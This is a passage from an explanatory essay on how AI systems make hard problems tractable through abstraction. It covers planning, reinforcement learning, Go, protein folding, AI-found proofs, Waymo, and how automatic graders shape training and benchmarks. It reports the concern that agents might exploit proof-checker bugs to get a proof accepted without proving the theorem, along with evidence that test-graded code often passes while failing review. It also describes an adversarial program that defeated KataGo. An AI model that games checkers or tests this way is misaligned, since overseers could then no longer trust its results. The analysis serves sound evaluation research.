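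Even if a solver can refine every abstract plan, so that p is 1, abstraction can make planning much less efficient. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem that amounts to a stack of paired switches, all off at the start. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair. In each pair, the left switch can be flipped only while both switches in the pair below are on, and the right switch only while both are off. The switches in the bottom pair can be flipped at any time.

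The efficient method is to turn on the top right switch while everything below it is still off, then the pair below, and finally the top left switch. With n switches this takes n moves. A hierarchy that deals with the left switch first makes the solver turn the pair below on and then off again before moving the right switch. Turning that pair on or off requires the same detour with any pair below it, so the number of moves more than doubles with every extra pair, to 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2. The solver then needs 6 moves for four switches, 2,046 for 20 and about 2.1 million for 40.

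ALPINE might choose either order. Bacchus and Yang's refinement of ALPINE estimates how likely each abstract plan is to work, but that doesn't help here because the plans always work. A planner without abstraction solves the puzzle efficiently if it follows a simple rule of reusing actions already in its plan. Knoblock pointed out that one of ALPINE's rules would merge most of the levels in this example, and thought it should. Bäckström and Jonsson replied that the problem returns if the goal includes every switch.

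The stack of switches is artificial, but so is the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle that supporters of abstraction used to demonstrate its ideal savings. Neither shows how often abstraction saves work on real problems. Bäckström and Jonsson later wrote in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* that abstraction should take less time in total than solving the problem directly, and that this has proved "very difficult to achieve in practice". *Friends or Foes?*, a study of abstraction in several kinds of planner, found that even abstractions made by hand seldom improved performance unless the task contained huge amounts of irrelevant material.

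That exception could be important outside the laboratory. People who prepare benchmark tasks usually remove most of the irrelevant material, as with the frozen code and short problem statement in SWE-bench, whereas someone planning a picnic has to ignore nearly everything in the meadow. Results from planning benchmarks may therefore understate how much abstraction helps with real problems, although they may also overstate it because the parts of benchmark tasks are so neat.

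### Treating similar situations as the same

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers often simplify a problem by merging states. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its value is the expected total discounted reward.

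If a robot is arranging eight objects and each can be in any of ten places, the problem has 10⁸ possible states, and a ninth object multiplies that by ten. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) asked how much a solver loses if it treats similar states as identical. In one version, two states can share a group only if, for every action, the best total reward available after taking it differs between them by at most a chosen amount, ε. The solver finds the best policy for the groups, then in each original state takes the action it chose for that state's group.

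With rewards between 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

Merging can make the solver's estimate of each action wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), so the solver can choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. If it repeats this mistake at every step, the loss is multiplied by another 1/(1 − γ).

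If γ is 0.9, the maximum value is 10 and the bound is 200ε, so guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% of the maximum requires an ε of at most 0.0005. If γ is 0.99, so that rewards matter about ten times further into the future, the maximum value is 100 and the bound is 20,000ε. The same guarantee requires an ε of at most 0.00005, and once ε reaches 0.005, the bound equals the maximum value and guarantees nothing. Small differences between situations that a planner can safely ignore over ten steps may therefore matter a great deal over a hundred.

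The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that in a test problem called Minefield, the number of states fell as ε rose, and behavior stayed nearly optimal. In another problem, which had 100 states, the solver could not merge any at ε = 0 because no two had exactly the same values. Merging was riskier in tasks with a single goal, since a solver that merges away a fact it needs to reach the goal gets no reward. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) describes a navigation task in which one group of states covered too much of the map, so the agent had to choose its moves there partly at random and could get stuck. Dividing that part of the map more finely fixed the problem. The paper's proposed method chooses the groups and the policy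 together.

To decide which states to merge in Minefield, however, Abel first calculated how good each action was in each state, which largely solves the problem. This is fine for studying what abstraction loses, but it saves no work. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact abstractions often requires solving for the best behavior, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction".

A solver can avoid this by merging states with similar immediate rewards and transition probabilities, which it can compare without solving the problem. But the guarantee is then much weaker. For 100 states and a γ of 0.99, Abel and colleagues' bound is about 198 million times ε, so it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.0000005.

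### What it costs to find a good abstraction

*Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) proves that a small abstraction that gives nearly the best results always exists, and that the limit on its size is the same for every environment, however complicated. One way to get a very small abstraction is to group all situations that call for the same action. A doctor could sort every possible patient into "operate" and "don't operate", but would still have to decide which group each patient belongs in. The existence of a good abstraction is therefore weak evidence that real problems differ from benchmark tasks only in degree, unless someone can find the abstraction with less work than it would take to solve the original problem.

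Knoblock (1990), in *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving*, called finding good abstractions difficult "even for people". His program, ALPINE, still found useful ones in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of computing time for problems in its test domains, and they led to shorter solutions with much less search. ALPINE is this fast because it checks only a simple condition, that refining a plan never changes the facts the abstract plan has established. This condition doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists, and the paired switches satisfy it in either order.

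Finding the best abstraction is much harder. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that choosing the best of the orders ALPINE allows is NP-hard. Options are multi-step actions that a solver treats as single ones. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) reports that choosing the best set of options is also NP-hard, and shows that even finding a nearly best set can be intractable. These are worst-case results, so quick methods may still work most of the time.

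Checking an abstraction can also be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied when an input can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. For example, a delivery company could not delete the field that records whether a parcel needs a signature, because two orders with the same address might need different treatment. One such pair proves that a deletion is unsafe, but proving that it is safe requires showing that no such pair exists. Simas shows that this is as hard in the worst case as proving that a SAT problem has no solution.

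Tests can fail to reveal that an abstraction has discarded something that matters. Simas examined a program that recognizes handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all of the program's decisions. Over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, it needed 15. Most of those inputs may never occur, so the smaller set might do well in ordinary use, but the tests could not reveal that four of the five discarded blocks can affect the program's decisions. Simas could establish this without trying every input because the program was a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into a manageable number of groups. Knowing the structure of a problem can make an abstraction easier to check.

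An abstraction can also be worth finding even if it takes more steps to find than it saves on one problem, because it can be reused. If finding one takes ten trillion steps and using it saves a trillion per problem, there is a net saving by the eleventh problem. People learn most of their abstractions from others, as architects do with the floor plan. Language models learn many of the same abstractions from text, and researchers have begun asking models to produce new ones. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), a model receives a planning problem and a stated purpose and has to write a simpler version that suits the purpose.

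A proposed abstraction still has to be correct. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to produce abstractions for whole families of planning problems. If an abstraction is sound, meaning that it matches the original problems in the required way, any solution to it carries over to the entire family. Establishing soundness for a finite set of examples guarantees this only for those examples, and another problem in the family may depend on a detail that the abstraction leaves out.

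Much of the disagreement about abstraction is therefore about how often a new problem needs a new abstraction. If most real problems resemble earlier ones, a system that has learned enough abstractions can usually pick one and adjust it where it doesn't fit, much as Simon's architect does. If many are more like the cut checkerboard, where nothing works well until someone thinks of color, finding an abstraction may take most of the effort. The hardness theorems don't show which sort of problem is more common.

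### Changing the question

A solver can also make a problem easier by answering a different one. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a box in the next room and leave the door closed. A planner that leaves the door out of the problem and never adds it back will produce a short plan that doesn't do what the person asked. Refinement and repair prevent this by returning the plan to the original problem and making it meet all of that problem's requirements.

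Sometimes the person with the problem will accept a different standard. A nearly shortest route is good enough for a courier who wants to finish early, but not for a mathematician who wants to prove which route is shortest. Goel's designers tried to change their clients' expectations. A client who agreed would have had a new problem and a real solution to it, but a designer who changes the problem without asking the client solves only the designer's own version.

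A SWE-bench score counts solutions to the reduced problem but leaves out the step of returning them to the original project. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, which can be read as putting p for that step near 0.5. That value is tolerable if a maintainer can review a change quickly and ask for another, but a city choosing where to build a freeway would have an even chance of getting it wrong and no second attempt.

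## Four problems that were made tractable

People have cited Go, protein folding, the deepest conjectures in mathematics and city driving as problems beyond machines. AI systems now handle much of each, always by solving an easier problem than the original. Sometimes people found the easier problem and sometimes the learning system did, which affects how widely the same approach applies.

### Go

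In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. In 1997, soon after the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go.

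Chess programs of the time searched several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula, based largely on the value of the remaining pieces. Nobody could write a good formula for Go, where all the stones are alike and a stone's value may depend on a fight across the board fifty moves later.

AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, learned to judge Go positions instead of searching each line of play to the end. Its policy network was trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict 57% of their moves, and a copy then improved by playing against itself. A value network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo searched mainly the moves that the policy network rated as plausible, and evaluated the resulting positions by combining the value network's estimate with quick simulated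 games. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played Move 37, which its policy network gave a human player about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing.

People designed this abstraction and the system filled in the content. Later versions needed less human input. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

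MuZero, from 2019, plans with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. It has three learned parts. A representation function turns what the system observes into an internal state s. A dynamics function g takes that state and a possible move a, and predicts the reward r and the next internal state s′, written (r, s′) = g(s, a). A prediction function estimates which moves are promising in a state and how well the player will do in the end. MuZero plans by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, without reconstructing the board.

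Training adjusts the three functions until their predictions of rewards, good moves and final results match what happens in play. The internal states don't have to resemble the board, so they can leave out details that don't help with those predictions. MuZero equaled or beat its predecessor at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, whose screens show many details that don't affect the score.

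MuZero comes close to what Abel and colleagues wanted from an abstraction. They had to calculate how good each action was before deciding which states to merge, whereas MuZero learns what to ignore while it learns to play. Nobody defined MuZero's internal states, which is awkward for Roli and colleagues' claim that a learning program only relates variables its designers have defined. But MuZero's designers did supply the inputs, the available moves, the reward and a game that it could restart millions of times.

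The abstraction removes any guarantee of good play. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program was poor at ordinary Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, mostly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Self-play had rarely produced such rings, so KataGo had little training in judging them.

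### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find this shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take only three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible shapes, and testing ten trillion of them per second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Computer scientists later proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model where the chain bends along a grid.

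Real proteins often fold in under a second, but simulating the physics is very slow. Biologists mostly wanted to know the final shape, and they could get clues to it from evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. By comparing thousands of related sequences, researchers can infer which parts of the chain are close together and then work out a shape that fits.

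People found this replacement and were using it by the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, learned to extract much more from the same kind of data. Its network passes information back and forth between a table of related sequences and a table of amino acid pairs, builds a three-dimensional structure, and feeds the result back in for correction. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years and deposited in the public Protein Data Bank.

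The test was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many amino acids are close to their true positions. A score around 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median just under 60 on the hardest group of proteins. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 on that group and 92.4 overall. Its typical error along the chain was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

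AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape, but not how the chain folds or how it moves afterward. Some proteins switch between two or more shapes, and AlphaFold typically predicts only one, sometimes with high confidence. By one estimate, more than half of the proteins in animals, plants and fungi have at least one long stretch with no fixed shape, which a single structure can't describe. The archive also overrepresents proteins that laboratories could purify and crystallize.

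Protein motion, large complexes and drug effects remain hard to predict in 2026. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it sometimes predicts structure in regions that have no fixed shape, and that it may need many attempts to predict an antibody's position correctly. Even a perfect prediction that a drug binds to its target doesn't show whether the drug will help a patient or what else it will do in the body. About 90% of the drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they are toxic or don't work well enough, and nobody has an archive of 170,000 solved examples for predicting how drugs will act in patients.

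### Mathematics

The first half of Jack Morris's joke came true on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any number x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error grows hardly faster than the square root of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, while the square root of a trillion is only a million.

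A proof checker turns such a question into a search for a text that the checker will accept. Trying every text is hopeless, since even ten choices per line would give 10^17,000,000 candidates for a proof as long as Alpöge's. A language model instead proposes ideas based on the mathematics it has learned, and the checker rejects those that fail. Models wrote formal proofs badly until the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In early September, Anthropic announced that its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the most widely used language for such proofs, in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours. Anthropic reports that the only mathematics people wrote in the 11-day run was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, so they also chose the subgoals.

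In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On October 6 it released 372 more results, by the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), from about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted. OpenAI described 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

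Alpöge published his proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Experts certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had already vetted, and that several independent checkers accept it.

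Some of those checkers were very new. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false result, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. A checker that is reliable enough for human authors may need strengthening when the solver is very capable.

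### New concepts or new combinations

The clearest evidence that AI recombined known ideas is OpenAI's October proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis with most of the same consequences. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), OpenAI's proof needed none and relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

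For Navier–Stokes, people found the crucial simplification. The official problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which most researchers had paid little attention to. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that a carefully chosen force might be enough to make the equations break down, and OpenAI's system used their approach, Scientific American reports. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had already used the approach with Anthropic's models to find a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

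The Riemann proof is harder to classify. It draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a number theorist cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It also descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s for a related problem. But the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas", and one step surprised Alpöge. Mathematicians already used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, but Claude suggested chaining about √x of them, or a thousand when x is a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows that these chains help prove the one hard estimate, while the steps from the estimate to the hypothesis are well understood.

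Whether that counts as a new concept or a very bold use of an old one is partly a matter of taste. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which was also a legal but startling use of familiar pieces. A better test will be whether mathematicians use a definition or technique from the proof elsewhere. That will take time because few people understand the proof yet. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with AI, reduces the key inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

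Even pure recombination of existing concepts would be an important result. The solution to the cut checkerboard uses color, a familiar concept, but someone still had to think of applying it. The quasi-Riemann proof also shows that experts can be wrong about which problems need new concepts, so a long history of human failure is weak evidence that a problem requires something AI lacks. But OpenAI's model didn't solve about 90% of the problems it attempted in October, and nobody knows how many of those need a concept that doesn't exist yet.

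It is also unclear how much the people contributed. Torres summarizes a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing the proof and took it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the comparison understated Alpöge's agency, and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement or how much of it came from access to better models.

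A checked proof doesn't explain why the result is true. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one doesn't. McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes* that the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes a result's "first proof" from its "right proof". The proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of the work of understanding why remains.

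The Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest problems ever posed, but it is hardly messy. Its statement is short and exact, its rules don't change while the solver works, and a failed attempt uses up only time and computing. By contrast, one AM-Bench task was to count the lines in a file, and agents could still fail it if the request didn't mention counting. Difficulty and messiness are separate, so success on hard problems is weak evidence about performance on messy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover an enormous amount of work, including much of AI research, but not problems for which nobody has a definite test.

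### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. In a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert that year, none got further than about seven miles.

The full problem of self-driving is to drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, replaced it with a smaller one. Before offering rides in an area, Waymo maps the lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights in detail, so the car mainly has to track what moves or has changed. Laser sensors measure distances that a human driver has to judge by eye. One generation of the car carried 29 cameras, five laser sensors and six radars. The cars stay inside a service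 area, and Waymo can suspend the service in bad weather. In unclear situations, the car can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path but does not drive the car.

People made almost all of these simplifications. Within the simplified problem, learned networks recognize objects, predict what other road users will do and help choose the car's path. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules for a left turn, but engineers didn't have to, because the networks learned from examples.

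By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo was assessing its own product, but the figures rest largely on crash reports that federal rules require. The distance is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.3 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

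The reduced problem can also stop matching the real one. In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of intersections by treating the dead lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Remote help is an easy fix when failures come one at a time, but the outage caused the same failure all over the city.

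Cities have adapted to vehicles before, rebuilding their streets, signals and laws for human-driven cars. But because Waymo drives in prepared areas with staff on call, its record is strong evidence about driving under those conditions and much weaker evidence about driving on an unmapped, snowy country road.

### What each solution needed

| Problem | What the system learned from | What decided whether it was right |
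|---|---|---|
| Go | Millions of games against itself | The rules of the game |
| Protein structure | About 170,000 measured structures and many related sequences | New laboratory measurements |
| Mathematics | Published mathematics and its own attempts | A proof checker, for formal proofs |
| Driving | Recorded driving and simulated traffic | Road tests and crash records |

Go had the best conditions, because a program that follows its rules reproduces the game exactly. A traffic simulator only approximates real traffic, so engineers have to keep comparing it with actual roads.

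Some business decisions offer similar conditions. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of customers and learn within days which one sells more. But a company deciding whether to enter a new country may make that choice once, wait years for the result, and then be unable to separate the effect of the choice from everything else that changed. The company can simulate the market, but if the simulation is wrong, a system that practices in it will learn the wrong lessons.

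Public policy problems are usually harder to make tractable. There are only about 200 countries, each with its own history, and governments can't rerun a decade with a different tax. Even perfect data wouldn't settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, as Rittel and Webber argued. Narrower questions, such as which of two reminder letters gets more people to pay on time, can be easier.

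A laboratory experiment either gives the predicted result or doesn't, but running it can be slow and expensive. Replacing the 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly estimated cost of roughly $100,000 per structure. Robots can quickly produce data for some chemical and biological questions, but learning whether a drug prevents dementia still takes years of watching patients.

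### Who did the abstracting

A skeptic can read all four cases as human achievements. People wrote the rules of Go, measured the proteins, noticed that amino acids in contact change together, built Lean and mapped San Francisco. On Roitblat's view, this work is more anthropogenic debt, and the systems only finished problems that people had already made solvable.

That fits driving best and Go worst. Each successor to AlphaGo did without something that people had supplied to the one before, first the human games and then the rules used in planning, without playing any worse. In mathematics, the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote every intermediate statement but followed a proof that people had found. The quasi-Riemann proof used human techniques, but the experts who had developed some of them hadn't seen how to combine them. Protein structure is in between, because people found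 the source of the clues and the network learned to read them.

How much human preparation should count against a system also depends on how many problems that preparation serves. Lean can check a proof in almost any branch of mathematics, and the protein archive helps with proteins that nobody has measured. A detailed map of Phoenix is no use in Boston, although the mapping software can be reused there. If most real problems need something like a new map, AI will spread to them only as fast as people or other AI systems can do that preparation. If a few general tools like Lean cover many problems, AI could spread much faster.

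The skeptic's strongest argument is about goals. Go players agreed on what winning means long before computers existed, and Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had to decide what would count as success. Waymo had to decide part of that for its cars. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may be safest for its passenger but block an ambulance, and no amount of recorded driving settles how to weigh the passenger's safety against the ambulance's delay.

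## What cannot be graded automatically

Go, protein structure and formal mathematics all came with a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Evaluators use graders like these to test AI systems, and developers use them to train the same systems. This is a reason to expect systems to do better on benchmarks than on work without such graders.

### How a grader trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. When a test suite or proof checker supplies the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A simplified version for programming has five steps.

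1. The model attempts the same task eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts pass.
3. The program subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's score. The two that passed now have +0.75 and the six that failed have −0.25.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in the two successful attempts become slightly more likely and the choices in the others slightly less likely.
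5. It does the same with thousands of other tasks.

Developers don't have to show the model how to solve a task, or even know how themselves. But they need tasks of the right difficulty, because if all eight attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it.

The model also learns nothing about qualities that the tests leave out. If one passing attempt comes with clear documentation and another with none, both score 1. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* gives documentation as an example of something hard to test automatically. METR expected this kind of training to make AI systems better at work that programs can check than at other work.

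Maintainers could grade the attempts instead, but if each review took 15 minutes, grading eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time. Developers therefore have to limit human grading more strictly than test runs.

### Benchmarks go where the graders are

A benchmark also needs clear instructions and a grader that is inexpensive to run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Even if evaluators keep the test items secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them.

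Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how closely agent benchmarks match what people do for a living. They had a language model match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

Most of the benchmark tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields got very little attention even though people do most of their work on computers:

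| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also concentrated heavily on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Weighted by their importance in each job, these skills represent less than 5% of employment. The benchmarks largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

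Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favor fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. Their data show the imbalance between fields but not its cause. Another likely cause is that most benchmark builders are computer scientists, who know programming best. Either way, if developers train and test mainly on work that is easy to check, the average benchmark score will rise faster than performance across the economy, even if every score is accurate.

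Manual grading can widen the range of tasks a benchmark covers. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks from many occupations, had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, and its designers intended expert reviewers to grade the results. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report scores from a version graded by a language model.

Checkable work can be extremely hard. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, all with answers the evaluators could verify. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. An agent running GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of less than $3 per problem.

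### Scores that are too high and too low

The argument so far suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that they can also understate it. An agent may fail a task because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), exceeds a website's limit on requests or gets stuck on an awkward button. A person could quickly clear one such obstacle, but could not do so across hundreds of tasks.

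Budgets also limit which tasks benchmarks can include. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Running a benchmark of 300 such tasks once would cost about $6 million. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure average performance on cheap tasks. But early warning of a new ability requires knowing what an agent can do at its best, with plenty of money and occasional help. Kapoor and colleagues propose a few long, closely observed trials for that purpose, such as one in which an agent published an app.

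OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified contains examples of both errors. The auditors examined 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the instructions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

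Another task, from Django, had tests that required an `edit_only` parameter, which the instructions didn't explicitly mention either. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway because it had learned in training about a later version of Django that included the parameter. This sort of flaw can therefore favor models that have seen the answer over models that haven't, so subtracting a fixed amount from every benchmark score can't correct for it.

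### What happens when people grade the code

METR twice measured how much automatic grading misses by having people review code that had been graded automatically. In the first study, from August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

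METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer, so the agent had still done useful work.

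Apart from mistakes in the core function, faults were about as common in the changes that passed as in those that failed. One would expect this if training had rewarded passing tests and nothing else, but four passing changes are far too few to establish that it did.

The March 2026 study was larger and in some ways more lenient. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automatic tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, a problem with all four passing changes in the earlier study. The original human fixes were also much smaller, averaging about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

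Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automatic grader. METR included the other 31, which covered 27 tasks, to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and found only one task where it had. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but 27 tasks is a small sample.

METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the maintainers' acceptance rate for human changes, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time got a score of 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic ones would be 35 points instead of 24. Some adjustment is fair, since a standard that human contributors often miss is a poor test of AI. But nobody knows why the maintainers rejected so many changes that their projects had already merged. It may be because the tasks were old, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, or because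 maintainers disagree with one another.

METR also sorted the rejections by main reason, and the mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

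Code quality improved even though tests don't measure it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training argument, that models improve only at what an automatic grader rewards. Training on the graded part of the work may have improved the rest too. Anthropic may also have trained for quality using, for example, human reviewers or a second model as judge. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

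They are also too noisy to show whether the gap is growing. The rates of improvement differ overall by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. In Sphinx, maintainers' scores rose 21 points a year more slowly than test scores, but in scikit-learn they rose 12 points a year faster. METR suggested in the August report that whether the gap reflects a fundamental limit may depend on whether language models can judge such work well enough to supply the reward in training.

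### Research ideas, with and without a measurement

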